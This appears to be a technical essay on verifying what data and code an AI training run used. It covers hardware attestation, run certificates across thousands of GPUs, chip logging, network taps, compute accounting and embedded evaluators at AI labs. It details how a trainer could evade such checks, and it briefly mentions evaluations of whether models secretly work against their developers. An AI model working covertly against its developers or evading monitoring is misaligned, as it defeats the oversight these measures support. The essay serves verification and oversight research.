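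Updates can't repair an old training certificate. Someone may rely on a certificate from 2026 for years, and a flaw that becomes public in 2028 could allow forgeries dated 2026. If the trainer had entered the certificate in a public log in 2026, the entry would rule out a later forgery, but not one made in 2026 by a trainer who already knew about the flaw.

### Someone has to read the program

A measurement identifies a program exactly, but it doesn't establish that the program is honest. The company could write a program that hashes the two public datasets and the news archive, then downloads the medical records and trains on all four. The processor would measure this program correctly, the GPU would run in confidential mode, and every signature would be valid, so only someone who read the code would find the download.

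Code written in good faith can also contain mistakes. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. A certificate can show that someone ran a program meant to apply this method, but not that the program applies it correctly.

Anyone checking the attestation has to look at more than the training script. Laminator's measurement covers the Python code, PyTorch and the other files the enclave uses. Gramine, the software that lets ordinary programs run in the enclave, has a settings file that lists files as "trusted" or "allowed". The enclave checks the hashes of trusted files but opens allowed files without checking them. If the training script were listed as allowed, the trainer could change it without changing the measurement. A virtual machine that lets an administrator log in and run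 new commands would have a similar weakness.

Reviewing a complete operating system and training library again for every model would be impractical, so AICert uses a fixed, public base image that reviewers can examine once. The trainer's code and data are separate inputs with their own hashes. Mithril Security states that AICert certifies only that certain code ran on certain data, and that users must examine both independently. Users must also trust AICert's server and verification software, which are open for inspection.

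The problem that led AIBoMGen to ban user code remains even with a fixed base image. The TEE protects the virtual machine from the rest of the server, but it doesn't automatically protect the software that writes the certificate from a training script in the same virtual machine. If the script could reach the signing key or change the recorded hashes, it could falsify the certificate. The base image therefore has to isolate the certificate software from the script, block undeclared network connections, and give the script only data that has already been hashed. A reviewer could then concentrate on this small set of restrictions, but would still need to read the trainer's script for data hidden in the code.

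### When the trainer owns the machine

Researchers have published physical attacks that undermine hardware attestation. Chip makers have generally replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access to the hardware. *PAL*M* likewise excludes from its threat model attacks that insert devices into the memory connections or swap GPUs, and Atlas excludes all physical attacks.

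This exclusion suits the original purpose of confidential computing, which was to let customers run private jobs on a cloud company's servers. Those customers mainly fear a curious administrator or a break-in over the network. When a certificate is used to check a trainer's claims, the trainer may own the building, employ the technicians and have months to work on a server undisturbed. Extracting one valid signing key could be enough to certify a run that never took place. A verifier could reduce this risk by accepting certificates only from servers in a data centre that the trainer doesn't control, but would then have to trust the data centre's operators.

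## Attesting a run spread over many machines

A hardware report describes one server, but a large model trains on thousands. Their reports can all be valid without proving a claim about the whole run, because the servers may have worked on different jobs, an unlisted machine may have joined in, or somebody may have changed the numbers sent between servers. The trainer has to rule out each of these before combining the reports into one certificate for the final weights.

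### How 2,048 servers share one model

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a run of this kind. At its largest, the run used 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2,048 servers. Each copy of the model was spread over sixteen servers. Each server held some of the layers, and its eight GPUs split each of those layers between them. The 128 copies worked on different parts of the batch and combined their gradients at every step so that they stayed identical.

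Each group processed 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 131,000 tokens. If the company with the medical records builds a similar cluster and leaves one group of 16 servers unattested, that group can train on medical text at every step. Medical text would then make up about 0.8% of the run's data. The group's gradients would reach every other copy of the model, while the other 2,032 servers would produce perfect reports.

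### The parts of a run certificate

Before training, the trainer can publish a manifest containing hashes of the code, settings, dataset and starting weights, along with the software measurements it will accept and a random number from an auditor. The manifest's hash identifies the run. Each server includes this hash and its own public key in its hardware report, so nobody can reuse a report from another job.

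A coordinator program then builds the membership list. It has to run in a protected virtual machine of its own, or the trainer could add any server to the list. With one virtual machine per server, the coordinator checks 2,048 processor reports and 16,384 GPU reports. If each check took a tenth of a second, one computer would need about half an hour, but several could share the work. The coordinator publishes a Merkle root of the list, and 11 hashes are enough to show that a particular server is on the list.

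Only listed servers receive the keys for the run's network links. The sender encrypts each message and adds an authentication tag, a short value calculated from the message and the key. If someone changes or repeats a message, the receiver rejects it. Encryption keeps the data private, but the tag matters more for the certificate because it stops the trainer from altering gradients in transit. Giving each pair of servers its own key is safer than using one shared key, because if any server leaked the shared key, an outsider could impersonate all the others.

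The servers also log what they read. If each group keeps a multiset hash of the records it reads, like the one in *PAL*M*, the coordinator can combine the 128 hashes into one for the whole batch. A missing or repeated record changes the combined hash, whichever group read it.

Hashing the weights takes more planning, because each GPU stores only part of the model and optimizer state. Meta also changed the layout during training. It started with 64 copies of the model on 8,192 GPUs, moved to 128 copies on 16,384, and used eight copies for very long texts. A hash of each GPU's share would stop matching after every change, so the servers should hash the weights in blocks that don't depend on the layout.

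The record for one uninterrupted stretch of training might then look like this, with invented values:

```
run identifier      e41c...
manifest            version 9, hash 70d2...
servers             2,048, Merkle root 6b0f...
starting weights    checkpoint 8d77...
records read        combined hash 3ac9...
final weights       checkpoint f215...
previous stretch    hash 92be...
signed by           coordinator
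```

The coordinator signs the record only if:

1. Every server on the list has valid reports with the right run identifier and accepted software.
2. All the servers completed the same steps.
3. The records they read match the declared data for those steps.
4. The blocks of weights combine to give the hash of the final checkpoint.
5. The starting checkpoint already appears in an earlier record or in the manifest.

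A verifier can check the coordinator's attestation and signature, or repeat these checks from the individual records.

One compromised server is enough to undermine the certificate. In Meta's layout, each server held the optimizer state for about 200 million of the 405 billion weights. If the company extracted a signing key from a single machine, it could add a false server and change those weights directly, or send misleading gradients to the other servers. The more servers there are, the more chances the company has to find one it can break into. Other servers could repeat a random sample of each machine's calculations, but this would bring back the extra computation and the gaps of replay.

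### How often the membership changes

A fixed list of 2,048 servers would not survive the first day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a record of 54 days in which the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions. The causes would affect the certificate in different ways:

| Cause | Interruptions | Likely effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
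| GPU faults, including memory | 268 | A server leaves, and its replacement needs full attestation |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | The job restarts, perhaps with new code |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | The servers may stay the same but need new connections |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | A server leaves and may return with different firmware |
| Other server faults | 21 | A server leaves |
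| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 | The job restarts |
| Planned maintenance and changes by engineers | 47 | The accepted measurements, settings or data may change |

Meta's table attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPUs, but its counts give 268 out of 419, or 64%. The table lists the largest category, with 148 interruptions, as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%.

Smaller jobs also fail, though less often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a model with 65 billion weights on 480 GPUs. The engineers kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use. When a server in use failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. A trainer could attest such spares in advance so that they are ready to join.

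*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a far higher failure count for ByteDance's ByteRobust system, more than 44,000 in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That would be one every three minutes, yet the system spent 97% of its time on useful training. The failures therefore can't all have been interruptions to a single job, and Meta's record is a better guide to how often a run restarts.

Meta doesn't report how many servers it replaced. If every GPU fault, server fault and unplanned maintenance event removed one server, the run would have lost 321, or about six a day. Attesting only the replacements would take about 2,900 processor and GPU reports over the 54 days. Attesting every server again after every interruption would take about 8.6 million reports. A server that has kept running could instead sign a new challenge with the key in its original report to show that it is still the same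 protected machine.

Time could be a bigger problem than the number of reports. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes or how much slower a confidential virtual machine is to start. If these steps added one minute to each of the 466 restarts, the run would lose 0.6% of its time. Ten minutes per restart would take 6%, which is serious for a company that kept its GPUs doing useful work just over 90% of the time.

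Loading the weights should matter less. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found that confidential mode slows loading considerably, but each GPU in Meta's run had to restore at most 4 GB. At 3.5 GB per second, a low speed that Asad and Grunseid report for confidential mode, this would take just over a second.

### Carrying the chain across a restart

Suppose a GPU fails 130 steps after the servers saved checkpoint f215. The job loses those steps, so the record for that stretch ends at f215. The coordinator removes the faulty server and admits a spare. All 2,048 servers then load their parts of the checkpoint, compare the hashes with the record, and continue:

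```
stretch 211    from 8d77... to f215...    server list 6b0f...
stretch 212    from f215... to 27ce...    server list a93d...
```

If someone swapped the checkpoint in storage during the restart, the hashes wouldn't match. If the trainer loaded an older checkpoint, the new record would identify it, and a verifier could still follow the chain past the abandoned steps.

Meta made its finished pre-trained model by averaging several checkpoints from the final phase of the run, so the last checkpoint would not have matched it. The certificate would therefore need another record listing those checkpoints and the program that averaged them. Meta then put the model through six rounds of further training and averaged models again at each stage.

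The manifest has to change too. During the run, Meta increased the share of non-English text, used more mathematical data, added recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had found to be lower quality. A manifest written before the first step would have been wrong by the end. The trainer can issue new versions, each containing the hash of the previous one, and log each version before using it. A verifier would then see when new data entered the run.

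Firmware is harder to manage. Meta's automated maintenance, including upgrades to firmware and the Linux kernel, interrupted training at least once a day. Some upgrades would change the measurements, so the coordinator would reject the servers until someone approved the new values. The run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, and waiting for an auditor every day would undo much of that automation. The auditor could instead agree in advance to accept any version that the manufacturer has signed and not revoked, but servers could then use a flawed version in the run before anyone had examined it.

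Meta's engineers also turned on extra tracing without releasing new code or restarting the job. An attested program would have to limit such changes to a short list and log each one, because an engineer could use the same route to change the data. Confidential mode would also make faults harder to find. Meta relied on detailed timing of communications to find slow or broken machines, but Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA disables GPU profiling and precise GPU timers in confidential mode so that they can't leak secrets. Engineers can still take measurements from the CPU.

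### What encrypted links do to training speed

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how encryption slows training when every GPU holds a full copy of the model. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers that supported such training inside one protected virtual machine, so the researchers emulated the protection with GPU programs that encrypted and authenticated each transfer. They checked the emulation against the real confidential mode on a single H100. Emulated and real times differed by 1.3% on average for language models and by up to 16% for image classifiers. They couldn't check the multi-GPU results this way.

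The GPUs combined their gradients by passing them around a ring. With four GPUs, each divides its gradients into four pieces and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After three rounds, each GPU has the total for one piece, and three more rounds give everyone all the totals. In every round, each GPU has to encrypt and tag what it sends, then decrypt and check what it receives. With n GPUs, that makes 4 × (n − 1) security operations per GPU for each exchange:

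| GPUs | Operations per exchange | Time per step, compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | From 1.97× for ResNet-50 to 16.8× for GPT-2 Large |
| 4 | 12 | 8.68× on average, 41.6× for GPT-2 XL |
| 8 | 28 | 16× on average, 81.8× for GPT-2 XL |

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, slowed down the most because it needed 142 exchanges per step, compared with five for ResNet-50. Training programs send gradients in small pieces so that the GPUs can calculate one piece while sending another. This hides nearly all the communication time when the gradients are unencrypted, but with encryption, the security work for each extra piece takes more time than the overlap saves.

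Lee and colleagues therefore made the pieces larger. Raising their size from 44 MB to about 430 MB cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Training GPT-2 XL then took 3.03 times as long as without protection on four GPUs, and 1.62 times as long on two. Doubling the size from there made training slower, because it removed only one more transfer and each one took much longer to authenticate. Dividing the model's state among the GPUs, as Meta did, also helped, and in a test on two GPUs the slowdown was only 21%.

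These slowdowns are probably larger than they would be in large runs. With the GPT-2 models, each GPU processed only one example at a time, so it did little computation relative to communication.

Asad and Grunseid measured a much lower training overhead, 10–13%, using NVIDIA's own encryption of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. On their eight B200s, a training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it. Training the same model with 8-bit numbers raised the slowdown to 24%. They attribute all the extra time to encrypted communication and found that the calculations ran at full speed. Inference on a well-configured server was only about 1–3% slower.

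For a single modern server, these figures are better evidence than the emulation, because they come from real hardware and larger models. But neither study used more than eight GPUs, and the connections between servers work differently from those within one.

### From one server to a rack, and between racks

Gu and colleagues report that on servers with several H100s, NVIDIA's "Protected PCIe" mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. A cloud customer may accept this, since an intruder would have to tamper with connections inside the server, but a verifier who distrusts the server's owner has less reason to.

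The B200 encrypts NVLink, but traffic between servers takes a slower route. Normally a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. They measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between a processor and a GPU, and give 3.5 GB per second in another comparison.

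Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Each GPU was responsible for about 3.2 billion weights and exchanged their gradients as 4-byte numbers, or about 12.7 GB per step. Sending that much takes a quarter of a second over Meta's network links, which run at 50 GB per second. It would take 1.3 seconds at 10 GB per second and 3.6 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. Judging by the published batch size and speed, a step lasted about six seconds. Some of the extra time would overlap with calculation, but no published measurement shows how much.

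A planned technology called Trusted I/O should remove the detour by letting approved devices exchange encrypted data directly with protected memory. Gu and colleagues report that the Linux kernel gained initial support for it in February 2026, with more to follow. Both the GPU and the network card must support it before traffic between servers can avoid the detour.

NVIDIA's newest rack-scale system, Vera Rubin NVL72, moves the security boundary from the server to the rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. NVIDIA calls the system the first rack-scale TEE and says the previous generation's Grace processor didn't support confidential computing. A run on 16,384 GPUs would need 228 of these domains instead of 2,048 servers. Far more of the traffic would stay on NVLink, and the coordinator would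 have fewer machines to manage.

It isn't clear whether the protection extends beyond the rack. An NVIDIA executive quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* listed the processor, the GPU and "the NVLink domain" as protected. Racks are connected through NVIDIA's InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment, which isn't on that list. Software in the protected area could encrypt this traffic even if the hardware doesn't, so a trainer could still build a certificate for the whole run, though training might be considerably slower.

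None of this work attested a multi-server training run from start to finish, and it is unclear whether anyone has. *PAL*M* attested operations with a single H100. Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU training test was larger, but it measured speed and assumed the setup was secure. A run like Meta's would be about 2,000 times the size of that test.

### Machines outside the boundary

Meta's run used 7,500 storage servers in addition to its 2,048 training servers. The storage servers don't need attestation as long as the training servers check the hash of everything they read. At the storage system's sustained speed of 2 TB per second, each training server would have to hash about 1 GB per second, which is feasible. Whoever controls the storage could still withhold or delete files, but the training servers would detect any replacement.

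The data loader selects documents, mixes them in the planned proportions, and cuts them into tokens. If it runs inside the protected virtual machines, the measurement covers it. Some trainers may prefer to run it on separate machines so that the GPUs never wait for data. The company could then commit to clean documents and have an unattested loader add tokens from the medical records. To prevent this, either the loader's machines have to join the membership list, or the dataset's Merkle root has to cover the finished token sequences. In the second case, the verifier also needs evidence of how the documents became tokens.

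Later stages of training use more machines. For Llama 3, Meta had a model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used a second model to choose the best. People also compared answers, and their choices became training data. The list can include the servers that write and score answers, and these servers can record which checkpoint they used, but a chip cannot attest to why a person preferred one answer.

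In reinforcement learning, the model may also work in an environment, such as a program that runs its code, a simulated office or a live website. The training servers can hash every text and score that the environment returns. That record shows what the model learned from, but not whether the environment behaved as declared. The company could put the medical records in a simulated filing cabinet and have the model answer questions about them. Attesting the environment's software would reveal the records to a reviewer who looked for them. A live website belongs to someone else and can return different text each time, so the certificate could only list it as an outside input and preserve what it returned for an auditor.

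## Outside observers of a training run

The servers that sign a run certificate belong to the trainer. If the company with the medical records extracted enough of the servers' keys, it could certify a run that never took place, and log witnesses would only stop it from changing that record later. An outside observer, meaning a person or device that the trainer doesn't control, can add a measurement that the company didn't produce.

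Suppose the company trains on medical records but logs an invented run on clean data. At 14:07 on 3 March, an outside device records the hash of the weights on GPU 5,112. The company then has to explain how the declared run put those exact weights on that GPU at that time, but a replay with the clean batches won't produce them. The company could avoid the mismatch by actually doing the clean run on the watched GPU and training on medical records on an unwatched machine, where the device would not detect it.

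### Chips that log their own weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed putting the measuring device inside the chip. Each GPU in a large run holds a share of the weights, and the chip's firmware would log it as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its share of the weights to the trainer's storage.
2. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and the chip waits for a receipt before it continues.
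3. An inspector later reads the hash. The trainer has to produce the stored copy and a training record that leads to it.

The measurements have to come at random times, or the trainer could load other weights just before each one. The trainer keeps the weights, and the verifier gets only hashes.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so Shavit doesn't rely on them alone. Inspectors would visit the site, or have chips sent to a neutral place, and check each one's serial number, log and casing for signs of tampering. They need to examine only a sample. Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 H100s and hides a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. At the peak speed Shavit assumes, the run would keep about 1,200 chips busy for a year. If each chip logs a hash every ten days on average, a busy chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month:

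```
chance that an inspected chip holds evidence   1.2% × 95%        =  1.14%
chance that 200 inspections all miss           (1 − 0.0114)^200  =  10%
```

200 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of finding the run. Using more chips for less time doesn't help the trainer avoid detection. Finishing in 30 days would take about 14,700 chips, and 16 inspections that month would give the same chance of finding the run.

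Smaller runs are much harder to find. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end:

| Computation in the run, in arithmetic operations | Comparable model | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | PaLM | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | A projected model with 280 billion weights | 771 |
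| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | A projected model with a trillion weights | 60 |

If the rule limits how much computing a training run may use, the guarantee applies only to runs that use at least twice that limit, because a hash from early in the run could have come from a permitted run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts such on-chip features as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI. Some, such as firmware that runs only with a valid signature, are already common, but the logging itself is less advanced. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and every training program stores them differently. GPUs also run other jobs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without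 the necessary security features.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proof system depends on one, but a tap could also support an ordinary replay. The tap would hash each message between servers and send only the hashes to the verifier, so that the data stays with the trainer. The trainer could copy the tap's output and recompute the hashes to check that the tap sends nothing else.

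To check a message, the verifier picks a link and a time. The trainer hands over the checkpoint and batch for that step, and replaying the step should produce a message with the same hash. This would expose the unattested group of 16 servers that trained on medical text, because the gradients it sent came from text outside the declared batch.

The amount of traffic is a serious obstacle. In a run like Meta's, where each GPU exchanges about 12.7 GB of gradients per step, the cluster would send about 208 TB every six seconds, or 3 exabytes a day. No trainer could reasonably store that, so it would have to recreate the messages by replaying the step. The hashes would match only if the training were bit-exact. Hashing a few links at unpredictable times would make the taps cheaper but wouldn't remove this requirement. If the servers encrypt their messages, as a run certificate requires, the trainer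 also has to keep the keys so that it can recreate the encrypted messages.

Engineers could add taps to existing clusters, although Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need new hardware next to the chips. They list two tasks as open: designing suitable taps or finding existing ones, and showing from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related device, a secure processor beside each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could take less than two years to design and test.

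Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting traffic instead of recording it. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to answer users' questions but not to exchange gradients, so the trainer couldn't secretly add the machines that serve users to a training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

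### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting covers everything a site did, whereas a tap shows only what passed along one cable. The trainer declares what every chip was doing and when, and keeps the code and data for each job. The verifier replays a sample of the jobs and reads power meters or other sensors at the site. If the declared jobs use up all the available chip-hours, none were left for an undeclared job.

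The difficulty is deciding how long a job should have taken. The earlier estimate of 26 million GPU-hours for the Llama run assumed 400 trillion operations a second per chip. If the company reported that speed but its chips ran at 440 trillion, it would have 2.4 million GPU-hours to spare. That is enough for 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 12 times the computation used to train GPT-3. A replay of the declared job would still succeed, because the company did run that job.

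To close the gap, the verifier needs its own estimates of the best speed the hardware could reach and the power the job should draw. Baker and colleagues list both as open research problems, along with detecting code and data that a trainer has designed to fool a partial replay.

A power meter can still expose a cruder lie, such as a reported outage at a site that is drawing full power. It can't distinguish training on news articles from training on medical records, because both use the hardware in the same way. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify even the type of job if a government were trying to disguise it. They think it might be possible if inspectors first had temporary access to the code and could record what each type of job looks like.

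### A place to replay the evidence

All three devices produce evidence that somebody has to compare with a replay. The trainer doesn't want to give its data and weights to an outsider, and the verifier doesn't want to rely on the trainer's computers, so Shavit proposes a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, like the one Choi and colleagues suggest for their tests. The trainer brings in the data, code and checkpoints, and the cluster checks them against the hashes the verifier already has. It then replays the chosen stretches of training and releases only the result.

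The replayed weights may differ slightly from the originals, so their hash may not match the one from the chip. The verifier can instead check that the stored copy's hash matches the chip's exactly, which confirms that the copy is what the chip held, and then compare the copy with the replay using a tolerance. The weaknesses of a tolerance therefore still apply. The copy also covers only one chip's share of the weights, though Shavit argues, without proving it, that inventing a false run around a genuine share would be very hard.

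The cluster could be as small as 128 GPUs. In Meta's layout, that many GPUs ran one copy of the model and handled 1/128 of each batch. A cluster of that size could replay that share of a step in about six seconds and a full step in about 13 minutes, or roughly 110 full steps a day, not counting the time to load checkpoints.

Trust is harder to arrange than capacity, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order". Letting each side bring its own machine into a guarded room would reduce the need for trust. Both machines repeat the calculation, and a simple device compares the results. If neither machine receives the recorded answer beforehand, a rigged machine can't simply return it. But both machines need access to the trainer's secrets, so the trainer would have to make sure nothing except the final result leaves the room.

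Hardware faults can cause mismatches even in an honest run. If the verifier gets used to dismissing harmless mismatches, a dishonest trainer no longer has to hide the ones it causes. The trainer and verifier would need to measure the rate of false alarms on honest runs and agree in advance how to investigate each one. A chip fault typically starts with one wrong value, whereas training on a different batch changes gradients throughout the model, so tracing a mismatch to its origin would often help distinguish the two.

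### Runs that nobody watched

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the declared uses of computing from showing that there are no undeclared ones. A perfect replay does only the first. The company could truthfully document a clean run while training a second model on its medical records in another building. It could then release the second model under a different name, or have it write text for the clean run's dataset.

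Such a run could be small. Training on medical text with 0.8% of the Llama run's computation would take 512 H100s about 17 days. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. The company's medical run would fall well below that scale.

Governments would have to know where the chips are to find larger hidden runs. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together. Shavit notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors could count the chips there and keep a register of their owners. A customer who just wants to check a model card can't organise this, and even governments would struggle to find chips sold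 before the register began.

Monitoring will also give even honest companies a reason to use unwatched machines if deterministic settings and frequent pauses make watched ones noticeably slower. Shavit thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

A trainer can also mislead a verifier by splitting or joining records of real training. To stay below a limit on computing, the trainer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning record would instead have to name the earlier run and include its computing in the total.

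A company could instead join two runs, as in the earlier example of loading weights from a secret medical run partway through a clean one. Every measurement from the chips would be genuine, and a replay would fail only at the join. A tap on the site's outside connection might reveal the swap, because the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB and the company would have to explain why so much data arrived. But an employee could carry the weights in on a disk.

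### Evaluators inside the company

An employee who carries in a disk is also a potential witness. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies' work among their six approaches. These three are closer to ready than the devices because they don't depend on new technology, and they can reveal a second cluster that no tap covers. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

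According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to have independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would offer similar access.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. It acknowledged that no standards exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive such access. Anthropic says it can't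 publish everything relevant to safety, and gives details of computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. The evaluators are supposed to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

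| Organisation | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main training |

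Depending on the assignment, the evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the people responsible.

Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the pilot doesn't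 meet the promise.

Independence is another concern. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September arguing that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them.

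### Vouching for a training record

The results published so far concern risks and safeguards. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one on the automation of research. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI's four new assignments also deal with alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so none of them involves certifying which data went into a model.

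An evaluator who tests a model's behaviour can start when training is over and needs little more than the model and enough time. Even the time can be short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. An evaluator who vouches for a training record has to check a process that lasted months, and needs different access:

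| To confirm that | The evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The run used the declared batches | The right to choose steps without warning and replay them on a machine the company doesn't control |
| The company didn't write the log afterwards | Copies of the entries from the first day |
| No other run supplied weights or text | Job schedules, storage records and cloud bills for every cluster |
| The starting weights have the declared history | The same evidence about the run that produced them |
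| Engineers don't know of a missing dataset | Private conversations with people the evaluator chooses |

The access to checkpoints, code and data that OpenAI describes would give outsiders much of what they would need to replay the training. METR's work on the largest reinforcement learning run and Goodfire's presence during training also bring outsiders close to where they would need to be to attest to a run. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks, shorter than the 67 days estimated for the Llama run. An evaluator who arrives halfway through has to rely on the company's account of the first half.

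The list of clusters may be the most valuable item because replay cannot substitute for it. An evaluator who replayed 1,000 steps of the clean run without finding a fault would still know nothing about the 512 GPUs that processed medical records for 17 days. Someone with the cloud bills could ask what those GPUs were used for.

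## What a data commitment says about the data

Suppose an evaluator checks the cloud bills, finds no second cluster, and replays enough of the clean run to be satisfied. The evaluator can now vouch that the run used exactly the bytes committed to by the published Merkle root. But a hash identifies the bytes in a file, not their history or meaning. A customer may still wonder whether the company had the right to use the articles, or whether some contain medical records.

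### Where the bytes came from

The news archive's Merkle root would be just as valid if the company had copied the articles from a pirate site, deleted every story about itself, or had a chatbot write half of them. Ruling out each possibility takes separate evidence:

| Question about the archive | Evidence that would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the articles come from? | The publisher's signature, or proof that they came from its website | Whether the articles are accurate |
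| Did the company have a licence? | The contract, or the publisher's signed confirmation | Whether the publisher owned all the rights |
| What did the company filter out? | A commitment to the unfiltered archive, and an attested run of the filtering program | What was missing before the commitment |
| Did another model write any of it? | A trustworthy timestamp from before such models existed | The origin of anything newer |

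An oracle, the part of a trusted computer that fetches outside data, could prove a website's identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a weather report. An oracle can confirm that the report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining in New York.

Dataset licences are often unclear, so even an honest company can commit to a dataset without knowing who owns the text. Akgül and colleagues cite the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented problems with licensing and attribution in widely used datasets.

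EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but these summaries are the developers' own statements. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that compliance was poor in March 2026, about seven months after the requirement took effect. Four of the five summaries it reviewed passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. It found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. The European Commission could not enforce the requirement until later that year.

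### Inclusion and exclusion

A news publisher might want evidence that the company used its article, while a hospital might want evidence that the company didn't use its records. The hospital's request is harder to meet, as is true of any exclusion claim.

If the hospital is worried about one exact text, there is a shortcut. Before building the Merkle tree, the trainer sorts the items by their hashes. Suppose the hash of the hospital's text starts with 5c81:

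```
item 4,117     5c79...
               5c81...     the text would have to be here
item 4,118     5c90...
```

The trainer uses two ordinary Merkle proofs to show that items 4,117 and 4,118 are neighbours, so nothing lies between them. The verifier also needs proof that the whole tree is sorted, because otherwise the trainer could have put the text elsewhere in the tree. The method finds only complete items. If each item is a web page, it would miss a record quoted in the middle of a page, because that record has no hash of its own.

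Most exclusion claims name a category, such as "no medical records", which can't be hashed. Someone has to decide what belongs in the category, including whether a news story that mentions a politician's diagnosis counts as a medical record, and then apply the same criteria to every item.

### Searching for a benchmark question

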